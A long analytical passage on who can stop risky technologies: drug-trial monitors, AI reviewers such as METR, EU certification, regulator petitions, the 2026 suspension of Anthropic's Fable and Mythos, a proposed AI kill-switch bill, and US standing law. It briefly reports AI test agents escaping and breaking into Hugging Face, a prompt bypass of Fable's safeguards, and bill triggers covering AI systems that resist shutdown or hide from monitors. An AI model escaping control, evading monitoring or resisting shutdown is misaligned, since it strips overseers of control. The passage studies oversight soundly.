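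On December 2, 2006, Pfizer learned that the committee overseeing a trial of its cholesterol drug torcetrapib wanted the trial to end. Among about 15,000 patients, 82 taking torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial the same day, although the drug was one of its main hopes for future sales.

Sponsors have good reasons to follow the committee's advice, even though it isn't binding. Once the committee has recommended a stop, the sponsor knows about the danger, and the families of any patients who die later can use the recommendation in court. The recommendation also gives others a reason to use their powers. The doctors treating the patients may refuse to continue, the ethics board can suspend the study, and the FDA can put the trial on hold. By contrast, in the advisory version of the invented city's panel, nobody who received the statistician's letter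 had a duty to act on it.

The committee also sees the comparison between the treatments before the sponsor does, so the sponsor can't choose which results to show it. An AI company, by contrast, already knows what its records contain and decides how much of them to share with outside reviewers.

### Stanford's hold on research money

Ethics boards don't consider most effects on society, so Stanford University created an Ethics and Society Review for one of its AI grant programmes. Applicants describe how their research could harm society or particular groups, and what they will do about it. Faculty members from several disciplines respond and can ask for a better plan. Applicants can't receive the grant until they complete the process.

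Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the review, surveyed and interviewed researchers after its first year. All respondents were willing to go through it again, and 58 percent felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure runs from 37 to 77 percent. Respondents may also have been polite about colleagues whose approval they needed to receive funding. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the failure to involve the right people in the research, possible harmful uses, and unrepresentative data.

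The results suggest that researchers will tolerate a hold on funding, but a project that researchers feel has changed may not have become less harmful. The hold is also weaker than an ethics board's veto because it blocks only the grant. Researchers with other funding could go ahead without the review.

### The terms on which outsiders review AI

Outside reviewers of AI range from bodies that can keep a product off the European market to auditors companies hire under a voluntary agreement. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced models and reviews what companies say about their risks. The auditors in the last row come from an accord that President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026.

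| Reviewer | Who chooses it | What it may see | Where its findings go | Effect of a negative finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment body | Usually the provider | Technical files, data and, if necessary, the model | National authorities, with trade secrets protected | The provider can't lawfully sell the system |
| US government testers | The government | What companies agree to share | Unclear, because the White House withheld its testing framework | No automatic effect |
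| METR at Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Extensive internal data | The public, after Anthropic's redactions | No automatic effect |
| Auditors under the accord | The company | What the company agrees to share | A committee of the company's board | No automatic effect |

### European certificates

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* of a high-risk system before the provider sells it or puts it into use. Where an outside body must carry out the assessment, that body can veto the system by refusing to certify it. It examines the provider's documents and quality controls, can test the system, and may demand access to the model as a last resort. It can later suspend or withdraw the certificate. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, so a provider can't avoid a refusal just by relabeling the system as a new version.

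The provider can appeal the body's decision. A national authority can let a system onto the market temporarily while the assessment continues, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health.

Many "high-risk" systems are not subject to this veto. Providers of software for hiring, credit scoring or welfare decisions assess their own compliance. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside certification, such as many medical devices. The invented city's fraud software would probably count as high-risk, but the company selling it would certify it itself. General-purpose models such as Claude fall under separate rules that don't require a certificate before release. A provider that does need an outside body can usually choose which one to pay, as with commercial ethics boards.

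### Government testers

Government testers are independent of the company in a way that paid certifiers are not, but in the United States they test models by agreement with the companies. The Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar ones in 2024. An executive order in June stated that it did not authorise any mandatory approval of new models, as Perez notes. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on access that companies grant voluntarily.

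The June order called for a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to Fortune (2026). Officials may have had security reasons for the secrecy, but outsiders can't tell whether a model has passed a test without knowing what the test is.

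A voluntary arrangement can still delay a release. In late June, OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, though under protest. Two weeks earlier, the government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Perez attributes OpenAI's delay to its voluntary agreement, but the company had just seen what the government could do to a developer it considered unsafe. As with a drug trial, advice has more influence when the adviser is backed by someone who can stop the project.

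Compulsory testing wouldn't by itself give the testers a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal for mandatory government evaluation before release, under which the evaluator could not block the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would have little influence. A researcher whose ethics board is slow, by contrast, has to wait. The institute added that with only about five leading laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

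### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of how independent a reviewer can be when the company controls the evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

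METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because AI doubling the pace of progress is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR was far from certain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

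Because that range is so wide, the remaining evidence matters a great deal, and the public can't see most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these details could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since a rival would probably like to know how Anthropic speeds up its research, but readers can't check whether each redaction was necessary.

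METR had some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could share its main conclusions about risk freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure about it. Other experts might interpret that evidence differently, but they cannot see it. METR's independence from Anthropic makes its judgement more credible, but the public still has to take most of that judgement on trust.

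The access was still valuable because it showed METR how close Anthropic's estimate was to a doubling, which someone with only the public risk report could hardly have known. The public report, from August, put the speed-up of Anthropic's research from AI at less than double. In the private version, which METR also read, the company's central estimate was just below double, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

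METR has also criticised a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. Neither review could stop a model, because Anthropic's management may lawfully disagree with METR.

Such heavy redaction isn't inevitable. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside a company might escape its control, and that information may be less useful to a competitor than details of how to accelerate research.

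In all these cases METR had access because a company agreed to it, and a company that disliked a review could decline the next one. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to stop a system. A company could then no longer shut out an evaluator that criticized it, though someone would still need the authority to act on the findings.

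### Embedded evaluators and hired auditors

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside the laboratories, much as METR's staff had been doing at Anthropic for a month. Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement the same day. Evaluators who are there all the time should notice more than those who read a report afterwards. For instance, when OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to a security test in June, an evaluator in the building might have heard about it weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

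But hearing about the activity would not have entitled the evaluator to end the test. Amodei's proposal also could not set the terms for other companies. Each company would have to agree on which evaluators to admit, which systems to open to them and what they could publish. Unless a contract or a new law also gave the evaluators a right to stop the company's work, management would still decide what to do about a negative finding.

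Under the White House accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the auditor's task as assessing whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An ethics board has the much broader task of deciding whether a study should go ahead at all. If a company designs its controls to catch nine out of ten attempts by a model to break into other computers, and they catch nine, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls work as intended, even if the tenth attempt would be a disaster.

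Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported. The accord does allow that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. Trump also considered a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

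In December the companies agreed that each would hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract, a month before it must have the standards that the auditor might check.

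### Independence and representation

A reviewer can be independent of a company without representing the people its systems affect. METR examined whether automated research could lead to a catastrophe, which concerns everyone, but the public did not choose METR and can't replace it. A European certifier can check a bank's biometric system against the AI Act without consulting the bank's customers.

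Representatives may lack independence. The four claimants on the invented city's panel know from experience what happens when the department withholds a payment, but they depend on that department for their income. The statistician may be freer to criticise the software, but has no particular right to speak for claimants.

Sahoo and colleagues want affected communities to hold a veto, and they cite research ethics boards as a precedent. They also argue that people under surveillance should have as much decision-making power on a veto body as technical experts and ethicists. The precedent supports the veto better than it supports equal power, because an ordinary American ethics board needs a member from outside the institution, but that person could be a retired lawyer who has never taken part in a study.

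The federal rules for research on prisoners set separate requirements for the review board's independence and for prisoner representation. Not counting prisoners, a majority of the board's members must have no association with the prison apart from their work on the board. At least one member must be a prisoner, or a representative of prisoners with suitable experience. The first requirement limits the prison's influence over the decision, and the second puts someone on the board who knows how hard it can be for a prisoner to refuse.

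## Asking a regulator to stop a system

A regulator can halt a product without the maker's consent, but this helps an affected person only if the regulator chooses to act. Someone who wants a system stopped needs to know what the regulator can order and whether an outsider can require the regulator to make a decision. Under many laws, the regulator has a strong power to halt a product, but other people can do little more than ask it to use that power.

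Suppose a claimant in the invented city complains to the national data protection authority about the fraud software. If the authority may ignore her complaint, she has no more power than someone writing to a newspaper. She has external standing if it must investigate, answer with reasons and defend them in court, although the authority still makes the decision.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

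On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. On both flights, an automated control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

China grounded the plane the next day, and the European Union did the day after. Flight attendants' unions and several senators urged the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to do the same. On March 12 the agency's acting head said he had no basis for grounding the plane. He ordered it grounded on March 13, citing new evidence from the crash site and better satellite data that pointed to similarities between the two flights. The order took effect immediately, before anyone had established exactly what was wrong with the plane.

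The grounding lasted 20 months. In August 2020 the FAA published the repairs it intended to require and invited comments. Airlines had to install new flight-control software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and fly each plane without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots also needed new training.

Relatives of people killed in the Ethiopian crash commented on the proposed repairs. The FAA had to consider their comments but didn't need their consent. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, sued for the technical documents behind the decision to let the plane fly again, and in 2023 an appeals court allowed the FAA to withhold them. The FAA could ground the plane, and it published its conditions for lifting the grounding. Passengers and their families had no comparable power to make the FAA act on March 11 or to keep the plane grounded later.

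### Petitions to the nuclear regulator

Anyone can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to shut down a reactor. Section 2.206 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets "any person" ask the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The petitioner doesn't have to live near the plant or have suffered any harm, but must give facts that support the request. A board of NRC staff reviews the petition, and the petitioner can address the board. A senior official then either starts a proceeding or explains in writing why the agency won't.

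The petitioner is therefore entitled to an answer, unlike the people who asked the FAA to ground the 737 MAX. But the reactor normally keeps running while the NRC considers the petition. The petitioner can't appeal the official's decision to the commissioners who lead the agency, although they may review it on their own initiative.

In 2017, the NRC's inspector general examined the petition process and found that the agency had not issued an order in response to any of the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Some of those petitions may have been weak or concerned faults that inspectors were already pursuing. A petition can also prompt a plant to fix something without an order. Even so, a petition is unlikely to get a reactor shut down.

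If a regulator refuses to act, courts are unlikely to help. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs for executions, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. It reasoned that an agency has limited staff and must choose which possible violations to pursue, and that an agency that declines to act isn't using its coercive power against anyone.

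The presumption does not hold if Congress has specified when the agency must act. Federal appeals courts have found no such instructions for these nuclear petitions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the environmental group Riverkeeper asked the NRC to take stronger action over Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City. The agency refused most of what the group requested, and in 2004 an appeals court held that it could not review the refusal.

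Neighbours of a nuclear plant have a stronger position before it opens. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold a hearing on a licence if someone whose interests the licence may affect asks for one, and the hearing can end in a refusal or extra conditions. Few AI systems go through comparable licensing, so a request to stop one is usually about a system already in use.

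### Data protection complaints in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives disappointed complainants a better chance in court. It lets people complain to a national authority about how an organisation uses their personal data. If the authority doesn't deal with the complaint, or doesn't report on its progress within three months, they can sue the authority. They can also challenge its decision on the complaint in court, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that national courts must review such decisions in full.

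The authority may impose a temporary or permanent ban on processing the data. A ban in effect switches off software that scores people from their records. However, a complaint doesn't suspend the processing, and a complainant who proves a breach is not necessarily entitled to a ban.

In September 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-768/21 that a data protection authority doesn't have to use its corrective powers when doing so isn't appropriate, necessary or proportionate. This can be the case when the organisation has already ended the breach and taken steps to prevent it from happening again. The case involved an employee of a German savings bank who had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on. The customer complained to the data protection authority in the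 state of Hesse, which took no action against the bank, so he asked a court to make the authority impose a fine.

The ruling is sensible for a case like the bank's, because a ban or a fine might have done little for the customer by then. It could cause more trouble when an AI system's faults are hard to see. If the welfare department told the authority that it had dropped the address count from its software, the authority might consider the matter closed. The claimant would then have to show that the tenancy variable had brought the problem back. Unlike a nuclear petitioner, she could take that argument to a court, but she would need the department's data to prove it.

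### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used its power to restrict ChatGPT's processing of personal data on March 30, 2023. A fault ten days earlier had exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, appeared to have no legal basis for using the data to train its models, and didn't check users' ages. The Garante acted on its own initiative, so nobody had to win a complaint first.

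OpenAI blocked access from Italy. On April 11 the Garante set conditions for restoring access, most due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training even if they had never used ChatGPT, and ask users their age. OpenAI restored access on April 28, while the Garante continued to investigate whether the training had been lawful.

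The order was fast and changed the product, but blocking Italian users did not remove data about Italians from models that people elsewhere continued to use. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools for getting around it. Programmers may not be typical users, but the result suggests that a national ban can disrupt work and that people can evade it.

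Italy could act alone partly because OpenAI had no office in the EU that would have put another country's authority in charge. A company with its main European establishment in Ireland deals mainly with the Irish authority, and other countries' authorities can act alone only in limited circumstances. The Garante has since imposed similar restrictions on other companies based outside Europe. In January 2025 it blocked the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, two days after asking it for information. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Complaints from consumer groups had helped bring the issue to the Garante, although it could have acted without them. In October 2025 it restricted Clothoff, an app that generated fake nude images of real people.

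Communications regulators can also impose bans. In January 2026, regulators in Indonesia and Malaysia ordered temporary blocks on Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The two governments lifted the blocks within weeks after receiving assurances about safeguards.

### Complaints and stops under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act opens its complaints procedure to more people than the GDPR does, but gives complainants fewer rights. Under article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the act may complain to a *market surveillance authority*, the national body that checks whether products comply. A researcher or a claimants' union could therefore complain about welfare software without showing that it had used their own data. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work.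 The article sets no deadline for an answer and gives the complainant no specific right to challenge inaction in court, although national law may help.

The authorities' powers under articles 79 to 83 are much stronger. An authority that has good reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the act, the authority can require the company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. Other EU countries and the European Commission can object, and the Commission can then decide whether the national measure was justified and overrule it if not. An authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the act but still presents a risk.

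Under article 93, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. The act specifically lets companies that build products on such a model complain about its provider. An independent scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a possible risk. Ordinary users have no equivalent way to start the process.

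In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers the deployer's duty under article 26(5) to suspend a risky system. The complaints procedure, the market surveillance powers and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models started to apply on August 2, 2026. A claimant can therefore already complain about the welfare software. But the authority can't penalise the city for breaching duties that don't apply yet, so she would probably do better with a data protection complaint.

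### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government used export controls to make the company withdraw them. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before the launch and received its approval, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

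The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff, could use either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it switched both models off for everyone.

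The government did not publish its reasons. It had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

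The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, gave the legal grounds for the order but not the evidence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Neither fit the order well. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets a reply never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the technology to that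 user. The department might have answered that rivals can train their own models on the replies, which Anthropic has warned about.

The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added little danger, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that result.

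In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. S&P Global (2026) reported that other departments had not reviewed the order and that Kessler said the law didn't require them to.

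### How the models came back

On June 14, within days of the restrictions, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift them. Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington the next day. On June 18, a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), raised questions about this new use of export law.

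On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In his letter he mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on release protocols but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he also reserved the right to change the licence requirements later. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

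By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It worked in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and quick notice of serious bypasses. The staged return resembled the 737 MAX's in that the company made a repair and government researchers tested it. But the FAA had published its required repairs and taken comments before the plane flew again. Commerce negotiated with Anthropic in private, so nobody else could judge whether the new classifier was the reason for the return or the promises of access mattered more.

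### What users could do about it

Users had no formal role in either the stop or the restart. Amazon's researchers influenced the government, but Amazon had technical experts and access to senior officials. A hospital that thought Fable was giving patients dangerous advice could also have written to the Commerce Department, but export law would not have entitled it to an answer.

The order also hurt people who had nothing to do with the security concern. The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to both models while it was evaluating them. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, relied on Fable and had developers in Canada. On June 23 it sued the government to have the order set aside, and said it would also seek an injunction against enforcement in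 the meantime. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

Legion's complaint relied partly on its contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Courts readily recognise harms such as a lost contract or a stalled business, but Legion's harms supported an argument for switching the models back on. Someone who wanted them to stay off would have had no order to challenge, and *Heckler v. Chaney* would have been a serious obstacle to forcing the department to issue one. Once the government lifted the controls, the court had no order left to set aside, so the case may never settle whether the department had the power it used.

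### How courts review a regulator's stop

Legion's position resembles that of the companies that challenged the US suspension of deepwater drilling in 2010. The Interior Department halted work at 33 wells on May 28, just over five weeks after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Hornbeck Offshore Services and other companies that supplied boats and services to the industry sued. They would lose business under the suspension, although they weren't drilling the wells themselves.

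On June 22 the district judge, Martin Feldman, blocked enforcement of the suspension. US courts can set aside most agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", so in practice an agency has to give a reasoned explanation. Feldman found that the department had not explained why one rig's failure showed that every rig drilling in more than 500 feet of water was dangerous. The department had also wrongly implied in its report that the outside engineers who reviewed its safety recommendations supported the suspension.

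The department appealed and asked the appeals court to put the injunction on hold. The court refused on July 8, partly because the department had not shown that anyone was likely to resume drilling before the appeal. The stop largely continued in practice despite the companies' win in court. Four days after the refusal, the department issued a new suspension with a fuller explanation, and it lifted that suspension in October.

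Judicial review had some value here because it made the department explain itself better, but it was lopsided. Companies that wanted to resume work got a ruling within four weeks of the suspension, while someone who petitions the nuclear regulator to stop work may never get a ruling on its reasons for refusing. A regulator that expects to be sued only when it acts has some incentive to do nothing.

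The order against Anthropic might have failed the test Feldman applied, because it covered every foreign national and came without published evidence. But Congress has exempted export-control decisions from that kind of review. This is presumably why Legion argued that the department had exceeded its legal powers, not just that it had used them unreasonably. Secret security evidence may justify some of this exemption, but the exemption also makes a poorly founded order to stop a system harder to correct.

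### Bills to create a stopping power

At Kessler's hearing in July, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler did not think more regulation meant more security. He said AI companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new models.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would replace some of that improvisation with a written power. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on July 23. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Such companies would have to be able to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director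 of National Intelligence, could order them to do so after a "covered incident", which includes:

- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

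These triggers are narrower than the grounds for the June order. A bypass that harmed nobody would probably not qualify. The bill also excludes incidents that happen in structured testing, so lawyers could argue over whether the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face would count. The agents were in a test, but the test was no longer controlled once they escaped.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to keep obeying the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. Keeping the system off during an appeal makes sense after ten deaths, but the draft doesn't say what conditions a company that had fixed the fault would have to meet to restart the system.

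The draft bill gives outsiders no way to start this process. Companies must report incidents within 15 days of learning about them, but Hugging Face could not have used the bill to make the Secretary decide whether to stop OpenAI's agents. A customer in Legion's position also could not appeal the order, because only the company that received it can seek reconsideration or review.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three other proposals that would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give the government a veto by requiring approval before a company released an advanced model. A slow review would therefore delay the release, whereas under the Kill Switch Act the model keeps running until an official acts. Representative Lori Trahan's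 FRONTIER Act would also provide for evaluations and blocking orders, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help a company in Hugging Face's position recover its losses, but the government would decide whether to block a model.

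## Going to court to stop a system

A judge has to decide a case that is properly before the court, whereas a regulator can often decline to act on a complaint. A judge who finds a system unlawful can issue an *injunction*, an order to do or stop doing something, and anyone who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt. But courts need someone to bring the case, and Perez considers them too slow and too dependent on claimants to deal well with small harms spread over many people.

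A claimant needs standing, which she may have to show before a judge considers whether the system is lawful. If she wants the system switched off during the case, she also has to pass a separate test for early relief. Even if she wins, the order may protect only her. American federal courts are strict on all these points, while some other countries let organisations sue on the public's behalf.

### Injury, causation and redress

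Suppose the invented city is in the United States, and its software has flagged an honest claimant who has now waited six weeks for her money. She asks a federal court to stop the scoring. The US Constitution limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that a claimant must therefore show three things:

- *Injury*: she has suffered a concrete harm that affects her personally, or is about to.
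- *Causation*: the harm is fairly traceable to what the defendant did.
- *Redress*: a ruling in her favour would probably put it right.

She can probably show all three, because the flag held up her payment and an order against scoring would prevent another delay. Causation would be harder to prove if a neighbour's tip had already led an investigator to open a file on her.

The conservation group in *Lujan* could not show the injury it needed to sue. It objected to a rule that let federal agencies fund projects abroad without consulting wildlife officials about endangered species. Two of its members had travelled to study animals in other countries and intended to return, but the Court did not consider their loss imminent because neither had definite plans. The members' special interest in wildlife was not enough either.

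In the United States, an organisation can sue on behalf of its members only if at least one of them could sue alone. A claimants' union could rely on one member's six-week delay. A research institute that had only studied the software probably couldn't sue, however well it understood the faults.

The Court also noted that standing is particularly hard to show when the government's action or inaction is directed at someone other than the person suing. For example, a patient who sued a health regulator for failing to stop a hospital's AI would have to show that the hospital had harmed her or was about to, that the regulator's failure contributed to the harm, and that an order against the regulator would change what the hospital did.

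### Threatened harm and past harm

People often want to stop a system before it harms them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They sued on the day it was enacted because they expected the government to pick up their conversations with foreign clients and sources.

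The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the claimants lacked standing. It held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on five uncertain steps. The government would have to target their contacts, choose to use this power rather than another, get approval from a special court, succeed in intercepting the contacts' messages, and intercept the claimants' messages among them. The government kept its targets secret, so the claimants could only guess whether their contacts would be targeted. Some had taken costly precautions to keep their conversations private, but the Court held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen.

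A claimant could lose in the same way if the scoring is secret. If the welfare department never tells people that it scores them, someone who hasn't yet lost a payment may be unable to prove that she is at risk.

A person already harmed by a system can face a different problem. Adolph Lyons said that Los Angeles police stopped him for a traffic violation in 1976 and choked him unconscious although he offered no resistance. He sued for damages and for an injunction barring police from using chokeholds unless someone threatened deadly force. By May 1982, police chokeholds had been linked to 15 deaths.

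In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Lyons, whom police had choked, could presumably claim damages, but held 5–4 that he lacked standing to seek an injunction because he had not shown a real and immediate threat that police would choke him again. He would have had to show that he would meet the police again, and that either all officers always choked the people they dealt with or the city had told them to.

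*Lyons* may be less of an obstacle in a case about software, because a program applies the same rule to everyone, while police officers make their own decisions. If the welfare software flagged a claimant because of her old addresses, which she can't change, it will probably flag her again when she renews her claim. But a rejected job applicant who doesn't plan to apply again is in much the same position as Lyons.

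Los Angeles imposed a six-month moratorium on one type of chokehold during the case. The Court held that this did not end the dispute, because the city could lift the moratorium. Similarly, a welfare department that paused its software for a few months might still face a ruling.

American judges still rely on *Lyons*. In 2025 the Supreme Court suspended an order that barred immigration officers in the Los Angeles area from detaining people without reasonable suspicion. The Court gave no reasons, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the claimants probably lacked standing under *Lyons*, as Brett (2026) recounts in *Lyons, Remedies, and the Fourth Amendment in Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*.

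### Who counts as injured

In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report had an alert that he might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit agency TransUnion had added the alert using software that compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

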